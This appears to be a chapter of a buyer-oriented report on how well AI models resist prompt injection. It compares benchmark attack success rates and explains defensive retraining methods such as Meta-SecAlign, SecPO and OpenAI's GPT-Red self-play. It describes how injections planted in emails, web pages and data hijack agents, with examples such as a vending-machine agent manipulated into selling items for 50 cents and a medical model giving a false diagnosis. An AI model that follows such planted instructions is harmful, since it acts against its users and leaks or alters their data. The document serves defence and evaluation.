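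Success rates also depend on the attackers' skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. Because the average includes everyone who failed, a company worried about a determined criminal should expect a higher rate. Among the 24 models Gray Swan ranked, the rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's contests collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone.

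### How the leading models compare

In the July comparison on Gray Swan's static test, attacks succeeded far less often against Anthropic's models than against other companies' models. The chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Claude Opus 5.

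Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models did best, though the conditions did not obviously favour them. Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards, while competitors' public services may have had some. It also warned that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro were not comparable, because contestants had used that model while developing the attacks.

OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the opposite order from Gray Swan's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in figures from August, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, making Luna the most robust of the three. On Gray Swan's test, Luna was the least robust, with a 43.9% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.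 Since the ranking of three closely related models can reverse between tests, a small difference between rival companies' models on one test should not decide a purchase.

Which model is more robust can also depend on the kind of work. Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's test, but in Anthropic's test of web browsing without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 is the more capable model, so a company cannot assume that the most capable model will also be the safest to connect to the web.

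Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's card for its November models, lists a section on prompt injection in agents. A buyer considering one of these models should look up the attack success rates for that exact version rather than rely on its predecessor's.

### A test built on business tasks

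Many injection tests use short, artificial tasks that may not resemble real office work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is meant to be more realistic. It adds attacks to tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments for measuring how well models do paid work. One kind of task is to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. A program generates the attacks from patterns that PromptArmor's researchers have found in real products. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and altering systems without permission.

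PromptArmor reports its rates at k = 5, with a 95% confidence interval. The table gives ten of the 22 models on its leaderboard.

| Model | Maker | Attack success rate in PromptArmor's test | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
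| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error imply only about two hundred results per model. That is too few to tell whether GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 did better, but enough to show that both did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is based on roughly five successful attacks. PromptArmor believes that no other benchmark has recorded a successful attack on that model.

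Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded far more often here than on Gray Swan's test, at 10.0% with k = 5 compared with 2.0% within 15 attempts. Longer tasks, newer attacks and different settings could all contribute, but the two totals aren't enough to tell how much each matters. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse here and was well behind Opus 5 on both tests, so that part of the ranking looks more reliable.

Attacks succeeded considerably more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against the older Kimi K3, and the gap is larger than the margins of error. A company that upgraded from K3 to K3.1 Pro without testing again could have made its workflow easier to attack.

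PromptArmor sells services to companies worried about AI security, so it benefits if models look vulnerable. Its claim to have higher attack success rates than other benchmarks is partly a sales pitch. But the same interest also gives it good reason to look hard for attacks that work, which a model maker testing its own product may not have. The rates are useful evidence that such attacks remain possible, but less useful for estimating how often a particular company would lose data.

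### Questions to ask about a quoted rate

A buyer who gets an attack success rate from a salesperson or a system card can largely judge how informative it is by asking a few questions.

- Were the attacks direct or indirect? Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct injection for that model and 97.13% to indirect injection. For an assistant that reads strangers' email, the second figure is the relevant one. It means that about one attempt in 35 succeeded, compared with one in 10,000.

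- How many attempts did the attacker get, and is the rate a share of attempts or of scenarios? In the browsing test without added safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts but in 11 of 129 scenarios, or 8.5%.

- Could the attacker practise on this model, with the defences that the buyer would use? If the attacks were all written for older models, the rate is closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

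- How many different attacks were there? Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large haul of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. A model could resist thousands of variations on one idea and still be open to the next idea.

- How many scenarios did the test include? With 14, each one is worth seven percentage points. Even no successes in 129 scenarios, the result Anthropic reports for Opus 5 in the browser with added safeguards, is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

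- Which version and settings did the tester use? Extended reasoning made Opus 4.8 more robust in the coding test, but in the browser it did the reverse, and the success rate rose from 17.8% of attempts to 31.5%.

- Did the model still finish the user's task, and how often did it refuse harmless work?

- Who chose the attacks and paid for the test, and will the seller let the buyer repeat it? The most useful repetition would use the company's own assistant, with its real tools and permissions, invented customer records in place of real ones, and planted text in every source that an outsider can write to.

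## Retraining on a prepared set of attacks

Developers can try to make a model more resistant to attacks by retraining it on examples of them. The simplest way is to prepare the attacks in advance and pair each one with the right response. This is inexpensive and works very well on tests that use a fixed set of attacks. In the best-documented case, though, attacks adapted to the defense still succeeded most of the time.

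### The first attempts

In early 2024, Chen, Piet and colleagues tried in *StruQ* to give LLMs something like the parameterised query that protects databases. A developer submits the instructions and the outside text separately. A small, conventional program joins them with separators made of reserved tokens and deletes anything in the outside text that imitates a separator, so a job applicant cannot forge one in a CV. The model still has to learn that text after the separator is only data, so the researchers trained it on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

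After retraining, attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. But an attack called GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for an effective string of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%.

A few months later, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then text from tools. The model could not ignore everything below the top rank, because user requests should usually be followed. The training answers therefore followed lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Any instruction on a web page was treated as a conflict. In a conflict, the training answer was usually the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

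This training increased robustness by up to 63% on the researchers' tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. The researchers still expected their models to be "vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini, and other researchers have since added ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version with five ranks.

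Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued in *SecAlign* that methods such as StruQ made the correct answer more probable but did nothing directly about the answer the attacker wanted. In a classifier with two labels, raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other, but an LLM can produce so many different texts that making one more probable may barely affect another. SecAlign therefore showed the model both answers and trained it to prefer the correct one. Handwritten attacks then failed every time, and optimised attacks such as GCG mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The researchers concluded that their defence "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks".

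### How Meta-SecAlign works

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to larger models and to agents. The team, from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, published its retrained models and code so other researchers could examine them. The training data comes from a public collection of everyday tasks, each with an instruction and the data it applies to. The paper shows how the team turns one of these tasks into a training example.

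1. Take an ordinary task. The instruction asks for a recipe for whatever dish the data names, and the data is the word "omelette".
2. Plant a second task in the data. Here it is a question about the origins of yoga, which now appears next to the word "omelette".
3. Give the original model the first task without the planted question, and keep the omelette recipe it writes as the good answer.
4. Give the original model the yoga question alone, and keep its reply as the bad answer.
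5. Show the model the prompt that contains both tasks, and adjust its weights to make it prefer the recipe to the reply about yoga.

The model should not answer anything it finds in the data, so a harmless question about yoga teaches the same lesson as a dangerous request. Nobody has to label the examples by hand. The model can write the answers itself even if it is not secure, because it never sees the two tasks together at that stage. Using its own answers also avoids teaching it another model's writing style.

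The developer's instruction goes in a user message, and the data goes in a separate type of message, which the team calls "input" and reserves for untrusted text. The planted task comes at the start of the data in 45% of the examples and at the end in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, it follows a fake answer to the developer's instruction, as if the model had already finished. The team varies the position because a model trained only on planted tasks at the end learned to ignore whatever came last, even the user's real request.

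The full set has 19,157 pairs of answers. A developer can retrain Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, in under half an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Retraining the version with 70 billion weights took seven hours on eight newer chips. A company that runs an open model could therefore afford to do this itself.

The company's software would still have to put all text from outsiders in the input message. If the customer service assistant's software included a supplier's saved contract in the employee's request, the training would not protect against an instruction in the contract.

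### The loss

In the last step, training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Meta-SecAlign takes its loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), usually shortened to DPO, which introduced a way to train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)

where r_w = π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) and r_l = π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x).

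- x is the whole prompt, including the planted task.
- y_w is the answer to the real task, and y_l is the answer to the planted one. The letters stand for "win" and "lose".
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training answers prompt x with the text y. The θ stands for the weights that training adjusts.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
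- r_w and r_l are therefore the number of times as probable each answer has become since training began.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a constant, 0.1 in this case, that sets how strongly the training holds the model to the reference. A smaller β lets it move further away.

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the omelette recipe 20 times as probable as before and the reply about yoga 1,000 times less probable. The logarithms are about 3.0 and −6.9, which differ by 9.9. Multiplying by β gives 0.99, σ(0.99) is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.32. If the reply about yoga became a million times less probable, the loss would drop only to 0.17. The further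 the model has moved in the right direction on an example, the less that example affects the next adjustment.

### Static and adaptive results

The retrained models did very well on static tests. On InjecAgent, which tests whether planted text can make an agent call a harmful tool, *Meta-SecAlign* reports that the attack success rate against the 70-billion-weight model fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. In another test, the researchers repeated one command two to ten times in the middle of news articles, where training had never placed one, and the success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. None of the training examples involved an agent, so the model's resistance to attacks carried over to kinds of work it had not been trained on.

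GCG succeeded more often. After retraining, it broke the 8-billion-weight model in 20.7% of cases, down from 87.0%, and the larger one in 47.1%, down from 98.1%. This test is unusually demanding because the attacker needs the model's weights, but anyone can download them. The paper says that prompt injection is not solved.

Attackers who don't need the model's weights did even better in tests in *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Each test case is an ordinary text task with an extra instruction in its data. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR@k) for Llama-3.1-8B, with k in the second column.

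| Attack | Attempts per case | Success rate before retraining | Success rate after Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 6 | 98.1% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search | Up to 800 | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| TAP | Up to 800 | 100.0% | 84.6% |
| PISmith | 10 | 98.7% | 95.1% |

In the genetic search and in TAP, an LLM writes and refines the attacks. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model separately for each target. Extra attempts explain only part of the gap between the static and adaptive results, since PISmith had the highest success rate with only ten attempts. However, its attacking model had already been trained extensively against the same target.

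Careless scoring probably did not inflate these rates. An adaptive attack counted as successful only if three LLMs, each asked three times, all agreed that the model had carried out the planted instruction. The researchers checked 1,024 responses by hand and found no errors in the LLMs' verdicts. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO, so Meta-SecAlign's failures were reported by people who helped build it. They were also presenting its replacement, which gave them a reason to emphasise those failures.

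The same pattern appeared in a larger model doing office work. AgentDojo tests agents on simulated tasks such as managing email, booking travel and sending messages. The researchers applied the Meta-SecAlign recipe to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded in 26.9% of cases before retraining and 2.2% afterwards, but genetic search, with up to 800 attempts per case, succeeded in 81.3% before and 78.8% afterwards.

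That difference is two cases out of 80, much too small to show any benefit. The 95% confidence intervals, about 71% to 89% before and 68% to 87% after, overlap almost completely.

Retraining made the model harder to attack. A successful attack took 26 attempts on average against the original Qwen model and 109 against the retrained one, and the average cost rose from $0.88 to $5.92. But an attacker could make most of those attempts on a private copy of the open model, and a $6 cost would not deter someone trying to get an $88,000 invoice paid.

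### Why the protection did not carry over

*SecPO* traces the failure to the practice attacks and the training loss. The practice attacks were weak because each planted task was a random question or request, with almost nothing to make it look like part of the user's work. A model can learn to ignore such text without learning to treat everything in the input message as data. This fits the earlier finding by Ye and colleagues that current defences work largely by recognising familiar attacks.

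*LocalAlign* (Gong, Liu and Wang, 2026) found that the practice attacks were also easy because the bad answers were so different from the good ones. In one example, the real task is to say whether a weather forecast is sunny, answering true or false, and the planted task is a multiplication. The good answer is "True" and the bad answer is "98", so the model can tell them apart with little attention to where each instruction came from. Real attackers often want an answer much closer to the good one, such as a different product in a recommendation or a higher score for one candidate in a CV tool.

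Gong and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, with attacks that did not use optimised strings. These succeeded 45% of the time, and 56% when the attacker adapted them to the defence. After the team trained models on bad answers that were closer to the good ones, the rates were 7% and 9%. This team was also presenting its own replacement for Meta-SecAlign, but the results in *SecPO* are consistent with these findings.

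Those results come from DTaP, a collection of stronger static attacks on agents. Across 1,838 cases, attacks succeeded 50.8% of the time against the original Qwen model and 45.9% of the time after Meta-SecAlign retraining. In the 481 cases where the planted instruction closely resembled the user's task, the rates were 58.8% and 55.1%. In one of these cases, the user asked for a patient's diagnosis, and the retrained model followed a planted instruction to give a plausible but wrong one. On another static test, attacks on the same retrained model succeeded 2.2% of the time, so a hospital that had seen only that figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

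The DPO loss causes a different problem by keeping the model close to its insecure starting point. Under idealised conditions, minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising a reward for secure answers minus β times a penalty for differing from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty is useful when the starting model already behaves well, because it keeps training from damaging the model's other abilities. But the training prompts all contain planted instructions, which the reference model tends to follow.

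The loss measures how much the model has improved on the original, so it can be low while the model is still easy to hijack. Suppose that the original model, given the prompt with both tasks, was a million times as likely to write the reply about yoga as the omelette recipe. If training made the two answers equally probable, the loss for this example would be about 0.22, which is lower than the 0.32 in the earlier calculation, but the model would still be as likely to give the attacker's answer as the user's.

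SecPO strengthens the practice attacks and replaces the insecure reference. Each change further reduced the success of all three adaptive attacks, which supports both explanations.

### Training a model for a single task

Another approach starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. JATMO, short for "Jack of All Trades, Master of One", fine-tunes a base model on one task using examples that contain no instructions. In principle, the model then never learns to treat a sentence in a document as a command. *StruQ* credits the method with cutting attack success rates to below 1%, but JATMO's original tests used simple attacks.

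Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested harder attacks. They grouped Amazon reviews of beauty products into sets of three, had GPT-3.5 summarize each set, and fine-tuned three small base models on the resulting 1,500 examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions, on the same examples. They then planted instructions among the reviews, using 72 prompts meant to make the model add a particular word to its summary and 72 meant to make it give the date.

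The summary score in the table, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the wording of a model's summary matches GPT-3.5's version. A perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Starting point | Summary score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion weights | Base model | 0.29 | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Base model | 0.33 | 11.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion weights | Base model | 0.43 | 25.0% |
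| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Already followed instructions | 0.88 | 100.0% |

The models that summarised better were easier to hijack. Suri and McCrae suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows malicious ones better. They also think the base models had learned to follow instructions to some extent from their web training text, which is full of tutorials and other instructions.

The evidence for a trade-off is weak. GPT-3.5 generated the summaries used as the standard, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was bound to score well. Without it, only three models remain, and the two lowest attack success rates differ by only two attacks out of 144. The researchers also prepared most of the variation in the attacks beforehand with ChatGPT's help, so an attacker who adapted to each model might have succeeded more often.

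*Meta-SecAlign* gives the idea some support. It compared three Llama models without any defence, and the one best at following instructions was the easiest to hijack on every test. But retraining lowered the success rates of static attacks on all three. Claude Opus 5 also resists injection better than older, less capable Claude models. Greater ability seems to make a model easier to hijack mainly when its maker has not trained it to resist.

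Even if JATMO worked perfectly, its use would be limited because a company would need a separate model for every task. It could suit a tool that only summarises CVs, but the customer service assistant has to carry out whatever an employee asks, so it needs a model that follows instructions.

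## Retraining against an attacker that keeps improving

Meta-SecAlign's practice attacks stayed the same throughout training. In adversarial training, developers look for attacks that work on the current model, train it on those, and repeat. This takes far more computing power than training on a prepared set, but it has reduced the success of adaptive attacks much further in tests by university researchers and by OpenAI.

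### The training loop

A program tries many versions of an injection on the current model and keeps the one that comes closest to the attacker's goal. The developers then adjust the model's weights so that it does the user's task despite that injection. The adjusted model may fail in different places, so the program starts a new search. In mathematical terms, the developers want the weights θ that achieve

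min over θ of the average, over examples x, of [ max over a of L(θ, x, a) ]

where a is an attack planted in example x, and L is a loss that is high when the model gives in to the attack. The maximum refers to the strongest attack that exists. A search can only approximate it, so there is no reason to expect the model to resist attacks much stronger than those the search finds. Meta-SecAlign skips the maximum altogether and uses one prepared attack for each example.

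The method comes from image recognition. From 2014, researchers trained image classifiers on pictures with slight changes that caused mistakes, and computed new changes as the classifiers improved. A program can calculate whether making a pixel slightly brighter or darker is more likely to cause a mistake. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so finding text that causes an LLM to make mistakes is much slower.

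In their work on SecPO, Chen and colleagues tried a shortcut that altered the numbers representing words inside the model instead of the words themselves. None of the six versions did better than ordinary fixed attacks on a static test, and one reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 46.7% to 25.9%.

### Google's fine-tuning of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5, a commercial model, to resist these attacks. The team wrote varied conversations in which an agent used tools and handled private data, then used several automated methods to search for injections that made the model leak the data. To produce correct answers for training, the team added a warning against revealing private information, ran the model again, and discarded any answer that still followed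 the injection.

Attacks found against the previous model, Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. New attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. TAP, the method in which an LLM writes and refines attacks, succeeded 53.6% of the time at sending an email, down from 99.8%, and 94.6% of the time at creating a calendar event, down from 100%. The training data included attacks on the email tool but not on the calendar tool.

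The protection also depended on the kind of attack. Strings of random-looking tokens, which had succeeded 98.6% of the time in the calendar test, now failed completely, but attacks in ordinary language still worked. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the older attacks. They also used the same search methods in training and testing, so we can infer little from their results about attacks found by other methods.

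Google found no noticeable loss of ordinary ability, contrary to a common worry about adversarial training. But the team had collected its attacks before fine-tuning and did not search for new ones as the model changed.

### How SecPO searches for attacks

SecPO, from October 2026, repeats the search during training. Chen and colleagues started with the same 19,157 examples as Meta-SecAlign, each an ordinary task with a second task planted in its data. For each example, the program goes through these steps.

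1. It writes the planted task in eight different ways and puts each version into the data.
2. The model in training answers all eight prompts.
3. Another LLM, the judge, scores each answer from 1 to 10 according to how far it carries out the planted task, and suggests improvements.
4. A third LLM, the attacker, uses the scores and suggestions to write eight new versions.
5. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the program keeps the version with the highest score, and the model trains on it.

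The model trains on the best attempt from each search, even if that attempt failed. Training updates the weights after every 256 examples, about 75 times in all, so each search runs against a recent version of the model. After about 30 updates, the search rarely found an injection that worked.

Small Gemini models served as the attacker and the judge, and PAIR was the search method. The later tests instead used genetic search, TAP and PISmith. Genetic search and TAP resemble PAIR because in all three an LLM repeatedly rewrites an attack. PISmith trains a separate attacking model, so it is a stricter test of whether the protection carries over to other attacks.

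### The change to the loss

Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss keeps the model close to the way the original model behaves when it reads the planted task, which is an insecure standard. In SecPO, the frozen copy of the original model reads the prompt without the planted task. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β log s_w − β log s_l)

where s_w = π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean) and s_l = π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean).

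Here x_clean is the prompt x without the planted task, and the other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. The only difference from DPO is that x_clean replaces x in the two denominators.

Chen and colleagues derive the change from an imaginary perfect model. Such a model would answer an attacked prompt exactly as it answers the clean one, and would answer the clean one exactly as the original model does. Nobody has this model, but the two conditions together determine what it would do on every training example:

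π_perfect(y | x) = π_ref(y | x_clean)

The developers planted the second task themselves, so they have the clean prompt and can calculate the right-hand side.

In the omelette example from the previous section, for instance, the DPO loss was only about 0.22 once training had made the recipe and the reply about yoga equally probable.

Now suppose that the original model, reading the clean prompt, prefers the recipe by a million to one. The difference between the logarithms is then −13.8. Multiplying it by β gives −1.38, σ(−1.38) is 0.20, and the SecPO loss is 1.61. To bring the loss down to 0.69, its value at the start of DPO training, the model being trained would have to prefer the recipe by a million to one even with the yoga question in its prompt.

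On any single example, the gradients of the SecPO and DPO losses point in the same direction but differ in size. Here, SecPO's gradient is about four times as large. The two would be nearly equal if the planted task had barely affected the original model. SecPO therefore gives more weight to the examples in which the injection most changed the original model's preference, which a higher learning rate for DPO would not do.

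The derivation assumes that preferences follow a particular statistical model, and Chen and colleagues note that they have not shown their training pairs fit it. The retrained models' performance is a better argument for using the loss.

### What the new loss and the new attacks each achieved

SecPO changes both the practice attacks and the loss. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained models on attacks found by search with the old DPO loss. The table gives attack success rates on ordinary text tasks, with up to 800 attempts per case for genetic search and TAP and ten for PISmith. For Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the attacks the search had found against Llama.

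| Model | Attack | Meta-SecAlign | Searched attacks, DPO loss | Searched attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

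On Llama, most of the improvement came from the better practice attacks. Against genetic search, for example, they cut the success rate to about a third, and the new loss then cut the remaining rate by more than half. On Qwen, the loss mattered more against genetic search and TAP, perhaps because attacks written for Llama were less demanding practice for a different model.

The comparison is incomplete because Chen and colleagues report no result for the new loss with the old attacks under these three adaptive methods. On AgentDojo's static test, that combination reduced the success rate from 2.2% to 0.7%, so the loss seems to help on its own. But it didn't help in one test in which the attacker had partial access to the model's weights. After training on searched attacks, attacks on Llama succeeded 10.6% of the time with the new loss and 9.7% with the old one.

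The protection carried over to agents, although no training example involved an agent. On AgentDojo, genetic search with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in seven of 80 cases (8.8%) against the retrained Qwen model, compared with 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign model. With so few cases, the true rate for the retrained model could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. On DTaP, the collection of stronger static attacks, the rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%, though it was 12.3% when the planted instruction closely resembled the user's task. In the hospital example, the retrained model gave the correct diagnosis, whereas the Meta-SecAlign model had followed the attacker's instruction.

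The retrained Qwen model also resisted instructions written into images. An adaptive attack using such instructions never succeeded against it within 1,600 attempts per case, whereas it had succeeded in at least 77% of cases against the Meta-SecAlign version.

Retraining hardly changed the models' ordinary abilities. Across six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, the average score went from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. A model could do well on these tests and still fail to use helpful information in a tool result, so Chen and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a set of tasks in which later steps depend on what the agent reads. In one task, the agent looks up the rating of a pair of shoes and buys a replacement if the rating is too low. The retrained Qwen model completed 43 of 60 tasks, as many as the original.

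A low success rate against adaptive attacks can still be misleading, because the search for a working attack may fail even when one exists. When Shi and colleagues tested defences around Gemini 2.0, attacks adapted to a defence sometimes did worse than attacks developed without it. They suspect that the model remained vulnerable but the defence gave the search too little information about which attempts were promising. The same might be true of some of the cases that SecPO's testers could not break. But the testers used three quite different attacks, so this is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

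### The cost to each side

Training the Llama model took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, half of which ran the model for the attack search. That is more than 70 times the chip time Meta-SecAlign needed for a model of the same size, even though Meta-SecAlign used older chips. There were also fees for Google's models, because the judge had to score about 4.6 million answers.

Reusing the saved attacks avoids most of this expense. Retraining the larger Qwen model took seven hours on eight H200 chips and required no new search. The saved attacks also helped SecOPD, a retraining method for models that reason step by step. With Qwen's reasoning switched on, the attacks in DTaP succeeded 48.4% of the time after training on SecOPD's original examples and 15.5% after training on the saved attacks. SecPO's own experiments used models with reasoning switched off, so this is evidence that the saved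 attacks are useful for reasoning models too. With reasoning off, using the saved attacks in SecOPD cut the success rate of genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%. That is still well above the 13.3% for SecPO, which suggests that the saved attacks don't provide the same protection with every training method.

The mean cost of a successful attack on the Qwen agent rose from $5.92 after Meta-SecAlign to $34.90 after SecPO. The second figure averages only seven successes, and a few expensive ones raised it above the median of $13.20. The attacker's bigger problem is that the search failed within the spending limit in the other 73 of the 80 cases.

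The cost also depends on which LLM writes the attacks. Chen and colleagues got these figures with Gemini 2.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. They have since built a version of the search that uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 cases, or at most $2.50 per case, even if every attempt fails. So an attack can become cheaper even if the model it targets doesn't change.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

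SecPO's attacker adjusts its attempts within each search, but its weights never change. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an LLM that was itself trained to attack other models while those models were trained to resist it, an arrangement known as self-play.

Each exercise starts with an ordinary job for an agent, such as researching a question on the web, reading email or fixing code. The software picks an email, web page or small set of files where an outsider could have written something, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the agent to leak private data. GPT-Red can alter only that material. It may test drafts on the defending model and revise them based on its responses before submitting a final version.

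GPT-Red receives a reward if the final attack achieves the goal, but not if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The defender receives a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original job. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to adjust both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow style of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of models to encourage attacks suited to each model's weaknesses. In smaller trials, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more resistant to new direct injections than defenders trained against a fixed attacker.

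OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, with roughly as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. In scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human contestants had. It also successfully attacked an LLM agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

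OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had already used attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.2. In one exercise on scenarios outside the training data, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. The model also resisted every attack in a collection that human contestants had written against older models.

GPT-5.6 did less well on the hardest held-out attacks. For one test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Other tests used data sets that OpenAI had left out of training, or coding tasks, which it had left out entirely. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. A typical attacker would probably succeed less often than these results suggest, because the tests contain unusually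 strong attacks and some apparent failures are scoring errors, although a determined criminal would also discard the attacks that don't work.

### What outsiders cannot check

The exercise with a success rate below 4% used GPT-Red, the same attacker that had supplied GPT-5.6's practice attacks. The scenarios were new, but the model may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red. To check this, an outside researcher would want to run GPT-Red on other companies' models or see how much the training attacks overlap with the test. According to Chen and colleagues, production-scale training methods of this kind remain proprietary.

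OpenAI also doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Resistance to one difficult kind of direct injection, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6. Training on GPT-Red's attacks probably accounts for much of this increase, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI says it measured over-refusal but gives no figure, so customers can't tell how much legitimate work the model refuses as a result of the training.

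OpenAI's rate below 4% is an average over single attempts, so a company can learn little from it about what a persistent attacker could do. In the outside tests described earlier, attackers who could try several times succeeded far more often against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The best outside evidence that OpenAI's training helps comes from earlier models. Nasr and colleagues found that genetic search with up to 800 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 86% of AgentDojo cases. Chen and colleagues found a success rate of 11.3% against GPT-5.5, close to the 8.8% for their own much smaller model. GPT-5.5 could reason before acting in this test, while GPT-5.2 could not, which may explain part of the difference.

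### Two other approaches

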